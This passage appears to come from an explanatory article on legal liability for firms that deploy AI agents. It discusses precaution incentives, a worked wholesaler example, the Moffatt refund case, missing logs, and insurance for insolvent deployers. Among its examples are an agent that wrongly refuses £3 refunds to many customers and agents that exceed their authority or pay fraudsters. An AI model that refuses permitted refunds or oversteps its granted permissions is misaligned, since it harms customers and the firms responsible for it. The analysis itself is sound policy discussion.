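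Employees have always followed unofficial rules kept in spreadsheets or in their heads, so the problem isn't entirely new. But an agent may apply a bad rule to every invoice when a colleague might have questioned it. Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate their theory with examples chosen for contrast, which they don't present as tests. Researchers could test the theory by counting the rules in firms' agent instructions that conflict with written policy, and checking whether there are more of these conflicts where firms have outsourced work they must still answer for.

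### When liability makes firms careful

The California Senate Judiciary Committee argued that liability gives companies a financial reason to test and monitor their systems, and that immunity removes that reason. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent, but a firm counts only the share of the loss it would bear itself.

Suppose a wholesaler spends £400 a year telephoning suppliers about changed bank details, and this removes a 10% annual chance of losing £20,000. If the wholesaler would bear the whole loss, the calls save it £2,000 a year on average, so it should make them. If other people would bear 90% of the loss, the calls save the wholesaler only £200 a year, which is less than they cost, so it has no financial reason to make them.

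Liability can only make a firm careful about risks it recognises. People who trust existing law are right that the wholesaler has a strong incentive to be careful, because it bears the loss when its agent pays a fraudster. But it had the same incentive before the fraud and still gave the agent a login that could change bank details.

The incentive is weaker when losses are small and spread among many people. If a shop's agent wrongly refuses £3 refunds to 10,000 customers, the shop keeps £30,000, and hardly anyone will sue over £3. Even Moffatt, who had a screenshot and a claim for $880, waited 15 months from the first refund request to the tribunal's decision. A regulator or a group claim can combine small losses, so the CMA's power to fine a business is a greater deterrent here than the threat of separate lawsuits.

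Liability also fails when nobody can reconstruct the cause of the harm. Hydari and Muzaffar note that an agent may take different steps each time it receives the same input, so repeating the task may not reproduce the fault. Without a log, the injured party may be unable to show which company was responsible. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada offered no evidence of the reduced fare, so the tribunal inferred that any evidence the airline had would not have helped its case. If courts drew the same inference from a missing log, firms would have a good reason to keep one, but the claimant would still need to know which company should have kept it.

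Finally, some deployers can't pay damages. A company with £50,000 in assets loses no more from a £5 million claim than from a £50,000 one, so the larger claim gives it no extra reason to take care. Keith reports that the panel in Washington discussed compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents. An insurer could refuse cover until a firm restricted its agent's permissions. But it would struggle to set a fair premium, because nobody knows how often agents exceed their authority. Where an agent could do far more damage than its deployer could pay for, limiting what the agent can do protects outsiders better than a right to sue an insolvent company.
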